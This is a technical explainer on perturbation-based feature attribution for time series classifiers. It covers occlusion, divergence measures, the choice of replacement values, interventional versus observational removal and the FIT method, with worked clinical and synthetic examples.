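# Perturbation-based feature attribution for time series classifiers: masking, KL divergence and temporal dependence

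## What the methods try to find out

Perturbation-based feature attribution is a family of techniques for finding which parts of an input affected a machine-learning model's output. An analyst replaces part of the input, runs the trained model again and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the replaced part mattered. Computer-vision researchers developed the idea by blanking out patches of photographs, and others later applied it to time series such as intensive-care records, electrocardiograms and readings from factory machinery. The models in those settings are mostly neural networks, whose inner workings nobody can read directly, but a doctor or engineer who has to act on an alarm will want to know which measurement set it off, and when. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes perturbation as the main way of explaining a time series classifier after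 training.

Two properties of time series complicate feature attribution. Neighbouring values predict one another, so removing a single value may remove little information. A measurement can also influence an output that the model gives several steps later. Much of the difference between the methods is in how they handle these properties.

### Series, classifiers and attribution maps

A multivariate time series is a table with T rows, one per time step, and D columns, one per channel. A channel is one measured variable, such as heart rate. Each entry x(t, d) is an observation, the value of channel d at time step t. For example, 48 hourly readings of 31 clinical variables make a table of 1,488 observations. "Feature" means a channel in some papers and a single observation in others, and some papers transpose the table to D × T.

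A classifier takes the table and returns a probability for each class, for example 0.9 for "survives" and 0.1 for "dies". An attribution map is a second table of the same shape, with one importance score for each observation. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) defines the scores only by their order, so a higher score means that the observation matters more to the prediction. This minimal definition is sensible because different methods use different units. A score may be a drop in probability, a quantity of information or a setting between 0 and 1, so only the rankings are directly comparable.

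Some classifiers give one label to a finished series, such as whether a recording shows an arrhythmia. Queen and colleagues designed TimeX for this case. Other classifiers make a new prediction at every time step from the observations so far, p(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ), like a bedside risk score that updates every hour. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) presents FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which assumes step-by-step predictions. So does WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), the method in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021). *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) presents Dynamask, which covers both cases by letting the outputs begin at any chosen step. If they begin at the last step, there is one label.

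FIT needs a classifier that makes a prediction at every time step, because it scores an observation by how well it accounts for the change from one prediction to the next. An analyst could get a sequence of predictions from a classifier that gives one label per series by running it on longer and longer initial segments, but a classifier trained on complete series may behave oddly on partial ones. When there is a prediction at every step, a full answer needs a score for each pair of observation and prediction, since the heart rate at hour 10 may matter a great deal to the prediction at hour 12 and not at all to the one at hour 40. Leung and colleagues compute these scores and then average them into an ordinary attribution map.

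### Feature occlusion

The basic test goes by the name of feature occlusion. Replace one observation, rerun the classifier, record the change:

score(t, d) = f(X) − f(X with x(t, d) replaced)

where f is the probability of the class under study. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the same formula for images, with the removed patch multiplied by zero. Suppose a classifier puts a patient's risk of death at 0.9. Replacing the lactate reading at hour 30 brings the risk down to 0.5, so that reading scores 0.4. Replacing the heart rate at hour 12 brings it to 0.88, for a score of 0.02. For the clinical table above, 1,488 such reruns fill in the whole map.

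*Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks* (Suresh, Hunt and colleagues, 2017) is usually cited for occlusion on clinical series, though its method was coarser than the later version. Suresh, Hunt and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes a series step by step and carries a memory forward, to predict when intensive-care patients would start or stop treatments such as mechanical ventilation. They then replaced an entire channel with random numbers between 0 and 1 and measured how much the network's AUC fell. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Their scores therefore describe a channel's value to the model across many patients, and computing them requires the true outcomes. The later version scores one observation in one patient's record and needs only the classifier's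 output.

The same five channels were most important for predicting the start and the end of ventilation: pH, sodium, lactate, haemoglobin and potassium. Removing a channel lowered the AUC by as much as 0.30 when predicting the end of ventilation, but by less than 0.02 when predicting the end of treatment with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The drops for vasopressors may be small because several channels carried the same information, so the network could do without any one of them. Suresh and colleagues take them as consistent with earlier findings that the end of vasopressor treatment is hard to predict, but this explanation is less likely because their own network reached an AUC of 0.91 on that task.

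Replacing masked values with random numbers or zeros can produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. The classifier's output on such an input may be arbitrary.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The vasopressor result shows why "important" needs a definition. A set of observations is *sufficient* if keeping only them preserves the output, and *necessary* if removing only them changes the output.

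A perturbation can test whether an input is necessary for a prediction or whether it is sufficient, and one test can miss an input that the other finds. For example, an alarm might sound when either of two thermometers reads above 39 °C. If both read 40, removing one reading does not stop the alarm, so occlusion gives each thermometer a score of zero. Yet each is sufficient by itself, because the alarm still sounds when one reading is kept and the other is replaced with 37. If an alarm instead needs both a fever and a fast pulse, removing either reading silences it, so both are necessary but neither is sufficient.

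Some published methods test necessity and others test sufficiency, so two methods that disagree about an observation may both be right. Feature occlusion and WinIT test necessity. Tonekaboni and colleagues call an observation important if it comes close to reproducing the output distribution even when the other new observations are absent, which is a form of sufficiency. *TimeX++* (2024), a successor to TimeX, likewise keeps the selected observations and penalises any departure from the original prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar's Dynamask can test either. It fits a mask, a table of numbers from 0 to 1 that set how much of each observation to keep. In its standard form the mask keeps a small part of the series while holding the output steady, whereas in the "deletion variant" it marks the observations whose removal shifts the output most. They used the deletion variant for their hospital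 experiment and the standard form for their synthetic ones, so good results on both kinds of data are not quite evidence for a single notion of importance.

### Two meanings of "temporal dependence"

Claims to account for temporal dependence are common in papers on this subject, but they have two different meanings, which Leung and colleagues separate unusually clearly.

*Serial dependence* is the dependence of a value on earlier and later values of the same series. It makes the two-thermometer problem normal in time series. If a patient's heart rate runs 118, 120, 119, a person could guess the middle value from its neighbours, and a classifier can in effect do the same. Suppose a classifier responds to the average of the last ten readings, all of them 120. Replacing one reading with 80 lowers the average only to 116, while replacing all ten lowers it to 80. One-at-a-time occlusion would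 therefore give every reading a small score, even though the ten readings together determine the output.

A *delayed effect* is an observation's influence on predictions at later time steps. Leung and colleagues built a test for it in which the label changes two steps after the event that causes it. Any method that compares outputs only at the step when an observation arrives will miss this effect. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the more everyday example of a trading rule that recommends selling just after a price peak. Recognising a peak takes three consecutive prices, so today's recommendation depends on two earlier prices.

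Serial dependence is a property of the data, while delayed effects come from the way the classifier turns inputs into outputs. Either can occur without the other. A classifier can respond late to pure noise, which has no serial dependence, and a smoothly varying series can be fed to a classifier that uses only the current reading. Correcting for one therefore does not correct for the other. FIT deals with part of the serial dependence by using a generative model, trained on the data, to fill in plausible values for missing observations, but Tonekaboni and colleagues leave effects that are not instantaneous to future work. The distinction matters less for a classifier that gives one label at the end, because every observation has only a single prediction to influence.

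### Measuring how far the output has moved

With two classes, a change in output can be stated as a change in one probability, such as from 0.9 to 0.5, but more classes require a rule for comparing whole distributions. The simplest rule is to add up the absolute differences between the class probabilities. For a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), this gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Leung and colleagues call this sum the prediction difference.

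The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, comes from information theory. For an original distribution P and a changed distribution Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) · ln( P(c) / Q(c) ),

with the sum running over the classes c. For the same move,

0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

A nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms; with base-2 logarithms the answer would be 0.531 bits. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so a paper has to state which distribution comes first. Reversing the order in the example, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), gives 0.511 nats. Tonekaboni and colleagues put the classifier's original prediction first, so that the classes to which it gave high probability get the most weight.

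Cross-entropy, H(P, Q) = −Σ P(c) · ln Q(c), is closely related to KL divergence. In the example it is 0.693 nats, and subtracting the entropy of P (its cross-entropy with itself), which is 0.325, gives the KL divergence of 0.368. The original prediction P stays fixed while a method varies the input, so minimising cross-entropy and minimising KL divergence give the same result. Dynamask's use of cross-entropy for classifiers is therefore similar to FIT's approach despite the different formulas.

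The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by averaging the KL divergences from P and from Q to their midpoint, M = (P + Q) / 2. In the example, M is (0.7, 0.3) and the two divergences are 0.116 and 0.087, so the result is 0.102. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693, whereas the KL divergence grows without bound as Q approaches zero for a class to which P gives a nonzero probability.

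This last property can change a ranking. Compare two replacements, both starting from (0.9, 0.1).

| Measure | Output moves to (0.5, 0.5) | Output moves to (0.999, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.800 | 0.198 |
| KL divergence, original first | 0.368 | 0.367 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.102 | 0.033 |

The first replacement matters four times as much as the second by absolute difference, but equally by KL divergence. Choosing a measure therefore implicitly makes a judgement about whether a shift from "probably" to "almost certainly" deserves as much credit as a shift from "probably" to "no idea". None of the three measures has a sign, so a large divergence shows that the output moved, but one has to look at the probabilities to see in which direction.

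### The usual rival and the recurring tasks

Experiments nearly always compare perturbation methods with integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced for neural networks in general. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real input and accumulates the gradient of the output (its sensitivity to a tiny change in each observation) along the way. It then multiplies each observation's total by the difference between the observation and its baseline value. Unlike scores from simple occlusion, the resulting scores are guaranteed to add up exactly to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.

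Three tasks recur. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed the simplest, **Spike**, so that the correct explanation would be beyond dispute. Each series has three channels and 80 time steps, or 240 observations. The channels are independent of one another, but within each channel successive values depend on earlier ones, and two of the channels also drift upwards. Random spikes occur in all three. The label is 0 until the first spike in the first channel and 1 from then on, so the correct explanation is a single observation, that first spike. Later spikes in the first channel and all spikes in the other two have no effect on the label. An attribution map can match the rule behind the data only if the classifier has learned that rule, and here the classifier reached an AUC of 0.99. The delayed test by Leung and colleagues is the same task, except that the label changes two steps after the spike.

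In **State**, which is harder, a hidden process switches between two states over 200 time steps. The current state determines the average level of three channels and which channel sets the label. In one state, the probability of label 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the current value of the second channel. In the other state, x is the current value of the third channel, and the first channel is never used. The second channel averages 1.6 in the state where it sets the label, a value that gives label 1 a probability of 0.83. The third averages −1.5 in its state, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18. The input doesn't include the state, so the classifier has to infer it from the levels of the channels. The labels are drawn at random from these probabilities, so no classifier can be perfect. Papers differ on whether the correct explanation covers every time step or only the moments when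 the state changes.

**MIMIC-III mortality** uses real data from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Tonekaboni and colleagues extracted 22,988 admissions and trained a recurrent network to predict death within 48 hours from the preceding 48 hours of data: eight vital signs, twenty laboratory values and fixed facts such as age. They averaged the measurements within each hour, then filled gaps with the mean for vital signs and the last known result for laboratory values. A laboratory test performed once can therefore fill many consecutive cells with the same number, so part of the serial dependence in this dataset comes from the preprocessing. Their classifier's AUC was 0.79, and the one that Leung and colleagues trained reached 0.81. Both classifiers are decent but far from perfect,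 and an attribution map explains the classifier's prediction, which may differ from what was wrong with the patient. Nobody knows the correct attribution map for this task, so researchers judge methods indirectly by removing highly ranked observations and measuring the change in the classifier's output or accuracy.

### Scoring a map against a known answer

For Spike and State, the truly important observations are known, so an attribution map can be evaluated as a detector of them. An observation is flagged if its score is at or above a chosen threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged observations that are truly important, and *recall* is the share of truly important observations that are flagged. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

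AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. It depends only on the ranking, and a perfect score is 1. What counts as a poor score varies by task, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of observations that are truly important. That share is about 0.004 for Spike, and about 0.33 for State if one observation in three is important. When only one observation is important, AUPRC falls sharply if that observation is not ranked first. Leung and colleagues calculate that AUPRC is then 1/(2r) for an observation at rank r, under the usual way of joining the points of the curve. Second place out of 240 therefore scores 0.25, and fourth place 0.125. Leung and colleagues prefer AUPRC for this task because the more familiar AUC would still give fourth place 0.987.

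AUP is the area under the curve of precision against the threshold, as the threshold runs from 0 to 1, and AUR is the same for recall. Unlike AUPRC, both depend on the actual size of the scores. AUR equals the average score that the map gives to the truly important observations. A map that assigns 1 to everything therefore has a perfect AUR, so AUR can mislead on its own. Crabbé and van der Schaar rescale each rival method's map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, but a map with a perfect ranking can still have a low AUR. If two observations truly matter and a map gives them 1 and 0.1, with 0 for all the others, its AUPRC is 1 but its AUR is only 0.55. Methods that push their scores towards 0 and 1, as Dynamask does by design, have an advantage on AUR that is unrelated to finding the right observations.

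Queen and colleagues consider AUR less critical than AUP on their synthetic tasks because the predictive patterns there contain redundant information. A map that flags half of such a pattern may already include enough to determine the label, but its recall is lower because it leaves out observations the classifier did not need.

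## Choosing what replaces a removed value

Most classifiers need an input of fixed size with no missing values, so an analyst who wants to remove an observation has to replace it with another number. The observation's score then depends partly on the replacement. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analysed 26 explanation methods and found that three decisions define each one: how to remove inputs, which model output to observe, and how to turn the changes in that output into scores. The first decision is usually left to the software's default, which is often to replace values with zeros. This is risky for time series, because one reasonable replacement can give an observation a score near 1 and another can give it a score near 0.

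### Constants and random draws

Zero is the easiest replacement to compute, but its meaning depends on how the analyst prepared the data. If every channel has been rescaled to an average of 0, zero is an ordinary reading, whereas in raw units it can be an extreme one. For example, a heart rate of zero means cardiac arrest, so replacing the heart rate with zero gives a mortality classifier strong new evidence.

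The channel mean avoids that problem. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic et al., 2020) distinguishes a global mean, taken over all series and time steps, from a local mean, taken over all series at a single time step. The local mean suits series that are aligned in time, such as recordings of single heartbeats. It has little advantage for intensive-care stays, where patients are at different stages of illness at hour 30.

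Covert and colleagues show that replacing a removed value with the mean gives the same result as averaging the output over all plausible values only if the observations are independent of one another and the classifier is linear, meaning that its output for an average input equals the average of its outputs. Both assumptions usually fail for time series classifiers, because neural networks are not linear and neighbouring observations are not independent.

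The version of feature occlusion that Tonekaboni and colleagues tested replaces a value with a random draw from a uniform distribution. Their alternative, augmented feature occlusion, draws from the values that the same channel took in the data. A heart rate is replaced with a real heart rate, though possibly one from another patient at another hour. The replacement is therefore plausible for the channel but may not fit the time step. In the State task, for instance, the second and third channels average 1.6 and 0.5 in one hidden state and −0.4 and −1.5 in the other. A draw from the wrong state can pair −0.4 in the second channel with 0.5 in the third, a combination typical of neither state. Trends cause the same problem, since a value from early in a rising series is unlikely to occur late in it. Tonekaboni and colleagues blame such unlikely draws for the noisy maps that perturbation methods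 produced on Spike.

Augmented feature occlusion, which makes each replacement value plausible by itself, ranked observations better than uniform noise in some tests and worse in others. Switching from uniform noise to the augmented version raised AUPRC from 0.894 to 0.932 on Spike and from 0.023 to 0.025 on State, where both did very badly. On MIMIC-III, the researchers removed each patient's 50 highest-ranked observations and counted a larger fall in AUC as better. The mortality classifier's AUC fell by 0.068 with the augmented version and 0.095 with uniform noise, though the second figure has a margin of ±0.042. For a classifier that predicts treatments, the falls were 0.025 and 0.058, a gap well outside the margins.

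### Values from the same series or from another one

Carrying the last value forward means copying the channel's previous observation into the cell. Tonekaboni and colleagues do this in their removal tests, arguing that deleting a single measurement from a correlated series does not eliminate its effect. But the previous measurement is often a very good guess at the missing one, so copying it can keep much of the information the test is meant to remove. The score then measures the effect of the change since the last time step, so a dangerously high but steady lactate level scores almost zero. Preprocessing has already filled gaps in the MIMIC-III laboratory channels this way, so the replacement can be identical to the value removed.

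Linear interpolation draws a straight line across the gap between the nearest observations that remain. For a gap between times a and b,

replacement(t) = x(a) + (t − a) / (b − a) · (x(b) − x(a)).

If the heart rate was 100 at hour 10 and 120 at hour 14, linear interpolation fills the three hours between with 105, 110 and 115. Huang and colleagues chose interpolation because filling a gap with zeros or averages often creates abrupt jumps at its edges, which the classifier may react to. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) uses interpolation for the same reason. But interpolation needs a value from after the gap, which is awkward for a classifier that predicts at every step, because at hour 12 the reading for hour 14 does not exist yet.

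Replacements can come from a background dataset of other series. Each removed observation takes the value at the same position in a background series, and if there are several, the analyst averages the classifier's outputs. SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value from game theory, usually works this way. An input's Shapley value is the change in output when that input is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

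When a real background series supplies the replacement values, the scores reflect how the series being explained differs from it. If both series contain the same spike, the spike scores zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Mujkanovic and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over ten background series from each class.

The background may matter less than this suggests. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared an all-zero series with the average training series on five datasets and four classifiers. The two did about equally well in most combinations. Where they differed, the better choice could depend on the test. For one classifier on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, the average series did better when the test replaced top-ranked observations with values typical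 of another class, while zeros did better when the test corrupted them with noise or averages. Using several real series as the background improved results marginally but took much more computation.

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, call the all-zero series unrealistic and propose replacing removed values with a different average, found by averaging the series within each class and then averaging the class means. If 90 training series are healthy with a mean of 0 and 10 are ill with a mean of 10, the ordinary average is 1 and theirs is 5. Their average may still not resemble any real series, but they report that it outperforms zeros when the attribution scores are used to choose which channels and time steps to keep for training.

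### Conditional generators

The replacements so far ignore most of what the rest of the series reveals about the missing value. A conditional generator is a model that samples plausible values for the removed observations, given the ones that remain. The analyst draws many samples, runs the classifier on each completed series and averages the outputs. If S is the set of kept observations, this estimates

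F(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

the expected output given what remains. Covert and colleagues prove that this is the only way of removing inputs that is consistent with both the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. Replacement by zeros is consistent too, but only with an imaginary distribution in which every observation is always zero.

Generators range from simple to elaborate. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes one that finds the training examples closest to the input on the kept observations and copies the remaining values from them. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for models of data that vary in space and time, includes two neural generators and a formula that assumes normally distributed data. FIT uses a recurrent network that generates values from past observations. All of these are approximations, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that any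 error in the estimated distribution carries over into the scores.

### One reading, seven replacements

Suppose a channel follows x(t) = 0.9 · x(t−1) + noise, where the noise is normally distributed and the channel has overall mean 0 and variance 1. The noise then has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or a standard deviation of 0.44. Three successive values are 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. At each step the classifier outputs 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x(t) − 1))), so it uses only the current value. At the middle value its output is 0.988.

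| Replacement for 2.1 | Value | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (here also the channel mean) | 0 | 0.018 | 0.970 |
| Uniform noise between 0 and 1 | average over draws | 0.169 | 0.819 |
| The channel's own values | average over draws | 0.181 | 0.807 |
| Generator that knows the past | average over draws | 0.902 | 0.086 |
| Mean predicted from the past | 1.8 | 0.961 | 0.027 |
| Linear interpolation | 1.95 | 0.978 | 0.010 |
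| Last value carried forward | 2.0 | 0.982 | 0.006 |

This observation alone determines the output, yet its score ranges from 0.970 to 0.006 depending on the replacement. The two rows based on the past also differ because the classifier is not linear. Some of the generator's draws fall near or below 1, where the output drops steeply, and a single replacement by the mean does not capture their effect.

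Zero is the most typical value of this channel, so a check on the channel's values alone would never flag it. But after a value of 2.0, the predicted next value is 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, which puts zero about four standard deviations away. The series would fall that far in one step about once in 55,000 tries.

### Strange inputs and restored information

The large scores in the table are suspect because they come from out-of-distribution inputs. This does no harm in the example, where the classifier is a formula that gives sensible outputs for any input. But a neural network's training data may contain no drop from 2.0 to 0 and back, or may contain one only where a sensor came loose. The change in the network's output then combines the effect of losing the reading with the effect of the strange input, and the score alone cannot separate them. *Towards A Unified Information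 Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of perturbation-based attribution. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes one common form, in which blanked-out inputs bias a classifier towards one class, such as "healthy", even when relevant evidence remains.

A score from an unfamiliar input may depend more on one training run than on anything the network learned about patients. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that accidents of training, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples, affect a network's outputs even on familiar inputs. They probably matter more on unfamiliar ones, where no training example constrained the network. The paper looks for an argument beyond the input's unfamiliarity because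 the classifier does give that output for that input, and a classifier for which the input was familiar would be a different classifier.

Realistic replacements fail in the opposite way, because a good generator uses serial dependence to put the removed information back. A better generator makes this worse. If it were also given the next value, 1.9, its mean prediction would rise from 1.8 to 1.94, and the score at that prediction would fall from 0.027 to 0.011. These small scores correctly measure only how much the output depended on the part of the reading that could not be predicted from its neighbours. That might be useful to a nurse deciding whether to take another measurement, but it would mislead an engineer checking which readings the classifier uses.

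Training the classifier to handle missing values does not resolve the dilemma. If developers blank out random observations during training, the network learns that a zero can mean "missing", so such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But Covert and colleagues prove that an ideal network trained this way gives the same average output as using a perfect conditional generator would, because it has learned to fill in the missing reading from its neighbours.

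### Removing whole segments

Removing a longer stretch eases the problem, because values inside a long gap are harder to predict from the remaining observations. Suppose the last value before the gap in the example is 2.0. The value predicted from the past is 1.8 one step into the gap, 1.18 after five steps and 0.70 after ten, and the classifier's output at those values is 0.961, 0.673 and 0.230. Removing ten steps can therefore show a dependence that a realistic one-step removal hides, without introducing a sudden drop to zero. Carrying the last value forward does not benefit from the longer gap, because it fills all ten steps with 2.0 and the output stays at 0.982.

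The effect of interpolation depends on what the segment contains. In an electrocardiogram, the main spike of a heartbeat (the QRS complex) rises from a resting level and returns to it, so a straight line across the gap erases the spike. But if the segment covers several hours of steady fever, a straight line leaves the fever in place.

Removing a segment can also take out a whole pattern, such as a QRS complex, where altering a single time step would leave a damaged spike. Huang and colleagues object to single-step removal because it disrupts local dependence, and to equal-length segments because they may cut a meaningful pattern in two. They set the boundaries with *shapelets*, short characteristic patterns learned from the data. Papadeas and colleagues, however, found that equal-length segments usually did as well as or better than seven more elaborate schemes, and that the number of segments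 mattered more than the scheme. Their comparison did not include learned shapelets, so it does not show whether learning them is worth the added complexity.

Using segments lowers resolution because every time step in a segment is treated the same way. As Mujkanovic and colleagues state, this assumes that neighbouring points affect the classifier in similar ways. If there are too few segments, one may contain two important slopes and the unimportant stretch between them. Adding segments eventually makes it impractical to try every combination. Thirty segments allow 2³⁰ patterns of removal, about a billion. Mujkanovic and colleagues sampled 1,000 of them for each pass, and estimates from small samples are noisy.

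When segments differ in length, giving every time step its segment's full score ranks the steps in long segments too high. Papadeas and colleagues therefore divide each segment's score by its length, so each step in a ten-step segment with a score of 0.5 gets 0.05. This improved the results in most cases and made practically no difference when segments were equal in length.

### True to the model or true to the data

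The choice of replacement reflects a disagreement about what an explanation should describe. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) separates two aims. Someone who wants to describe the classifier can use *interventional* removal, which draws replacements without regard to the remaining inputs. Someone who wants to describe the patterns in the data can use *observational* removal, which draws replacements from their distribution conditional on the remaining inputs.

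The autoregressive series shows how far apart the results can be. Take the current value, 2.1, and the previous one, 2.0, and compute their Shapley values for the output of 0.988. With both removed, the average output is 0.181. Restoring the current value brings it to 0.988 under either rule. Restoring only the previous value changes nothing under the interventional rule, because the classifier does not use it. Under the observational rule it raises the average output to 0.902, because a value of 2.0 makes a high next value likely. Averaging over the two orders gives these scores:

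| Removal rule | Previous value, 2.0 | Current value, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.81 |
| Observational | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Observational removal gives nearly half the credit to an observation that the classifier does not use. This can happen only when a method removes several observations together, because an unused observation removed on its own scores zero whatever replaces it.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Observational scores gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. They suggest this could reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers left out.

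The first of their two main experiments favours interventional scores, and the second favours observational ones. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster when interventional scores determined the ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's interventional score is exactly the change produced by setting that input to its average. For gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their sparse linear model tended to pick only some genes from each correlated group, and observational scores recovered more of the 40 than interventional scores did. But a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional scores. That model took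 seconds to fit, while preparing the observational scores took six hours.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and that most uses of explanation call for being true to the model. Others take firmer positions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional removal for almost all purposes, because observational removal confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer observational removal in risk management, because interventional removal tests the model at points that never occur and can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large scores. Covert and colleagues also favour the conditional distribution, because the scores measure information in a precise sense only when it is used. The groups overlap, since Lundberg and Lee co-wrote both that paper and the one by Chen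 and colleagues.

When someone asks why an alarm went off, the case for being true to the model seems stronger, because the question is about the classifier. The drawback is that time series are serially dependent, so a replacement that ignores the neighbouring values will often not fit with them. Chen and colleagues note that the two rules agree when inputs are independent. Segments long enough to be nearly independent of one another come closer to that case than single observations do.

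### Recent attempts to avoid the problem

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* corrects the classifier's output without changing the replacement values. The correction needs only the class probabilities, so it works with any classifier. It is well suited to correcting a general bias towards "healthy". It is less clear whether it could correct a network's reaction to a sudden jump in one channel, and it does not stop realistic replacements from restoring removed information.

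Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, want to do without out-of-distribution inputs altogether. Under their definition, an explanation is valid only if it rests on unmodified data. This excludes the common way of computing SHAP, which mixes values from different examples. They accept that mixing can help to show how a classifier behaves across all possible inputs, but consider that aim of limited practical use. Their own method replaces nothing. It takes the classifier's predictions for an existing dataset and asks how typical the observed value is of each class:

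score = p(value | predicted class) − p(value | all other classes).

The method needs no further runs of the classifier, which helps when access is expensive or restricted. But like observational removal, it can assign importance to observations that the classifier does not use. In the autoregressive example, with exact probability densities and the classes divided at an output of 0.5, the current value of 2.1 scores 0.28, while the previous value of 2.0, which the classifier does not use, scores 0.33.

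## Scoring each new observation by the change it explains: FIT

FIT (Feature Importance in Time) scores a new observation by how much of the latest change in the prediction it accounts for by itself. It keeps that observation and uses a conditional generator to replace the others that arrived at the same time step, whereas occlusion removes one observation and keeps the rest. If a bedside risk score jumps at 3 a.m., FIT shows which of the 3 a.m. readings explain the jump.

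### The score

Write X₁:ₜ for the series up to and including step t, S for the channel or group of channels to score, and x(S, t) for its new values. Tonekaboni and colleagues define the score as

FIT(S, t) = KL( p(y | X₁:ₜ) ‖ p(y | X₁:ₜ₋₁) ) − KL( p(y | X₁:ₜ) ‖ p(y | X₁:ₜ₋₁, x(S, t)) ).

The first divergence is the *total change*, the distance between the current prediction and the previous step's prediction. The second is the *unexplained change*, the distance that remains when the classifier receives only S as new information. The score is therefore the part of the change that S explains.

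KL divergence is never negative, so no score can exceed the total change. A channel reaches that maximum if its new value alone reproduces the current prediction. It scores zero if adding its new value leaves the prediction as far from the current one as the previous step's prediction was, as happens with an irrelevant channel, and below zero if the new value alone moves the prediction further away.

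The sign of a FIT score does not show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk, because a channel that explains a fall in risk scores above zero, just like one that explains a rise. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a serious limitation in hospitals, where staff need to know whether a reading points to deterioration or recovery. An analyst can find the direction by comparing the previous risk with the prediction when only S is kept, which FIT already computes.

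The current prediction is the first argument of both divergences. This order gives the likely classes the most weight and penalises overconfidence. If the current risk is 0.9, a channel that gives 0.8 by itself leaves 0.037 nats unexplained, while a channel that gives 0.99 leaves 0.144, although 0.99 is slightly closer to 0.9. The entropy of the current prediction appears in both divergences and cancels, so the score is also a difference between two cross-entropies. Tonekaboni and colleagues interpret this difference as the average amount of extra information that S provides about the current prediction.

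### A worked example

Suppose a patient's risk rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in one hour. With only the new heart rate, the classifier would put the risk at 0.8. With only the new temperature it would say 0.25, and with only the new blood pressure 0.1. The total change is

0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146 nats.

For heart rate, the unexplained change is

0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats,

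so heart rate scores 1.109. The other rows of the table follow in the same way, with rounding only at the end.

| New values kept | Risk | Unexplained change | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (previous prediction) | 0.20 | 1.146 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 0.80 | 0.037 | 1.109 |
| Temperature | 0.25 | 0.951 | 0.194 |
| Blood pressure | 0.10 | 1.758 | −0.612 |
| All channels | 0.90 | 0 | 1.146 |

The scores are not shares of the change. Heart rate and temperature together score 1.303, more than the total of 1.146. Temperature moves the risk by 0.05 out of 0.70, about 7 per cent, but its score is 17 per cent of the maximum.

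FIT can also give negative scores to observations that matter. Suppose the risk stays at 0.5 because a worse blood pressure and a better oxygen level cancel out. Blood pressure alone would move the risk to 0.8, and oxygen alone would move it to 0.2. The total change is zero, and each channel leaves 0.223 nats unexplained, so both score −0.223. FIT therefore ranks both readings below a channel that had no effect on the prediction.

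### The algorithm

FIT needs the classifier's outputs but no access to its internal workings. FIT's public code, *time series explainability*, also requires the classifier's training series to train the generator, which does not need the labels.

1. Train the generator to predict the distribution of all channels at step t from everything before t.
2. Run the classifier on the series up to t and up to t − 1, and compute the total change.
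3. Fix the channels in S at their real new values, and draw values for the remaining channels from the generator, L times.
4. Run the classifier on each of the L completed series and average the output probabilities.
5. Compute the unexplained change from that average, and subtract it from the total change.

FIT has to average the predictions across draws before computing the divergence. If two draws give risks of 0.6 and 1.0, their average is 0.8 and the unexplained change in the example is 0.037. Computing a divergence for each draw and then averaging would give infinity, because the second draw gives zero probability to an outcome that has a probability of 0.1 in the current prediction.

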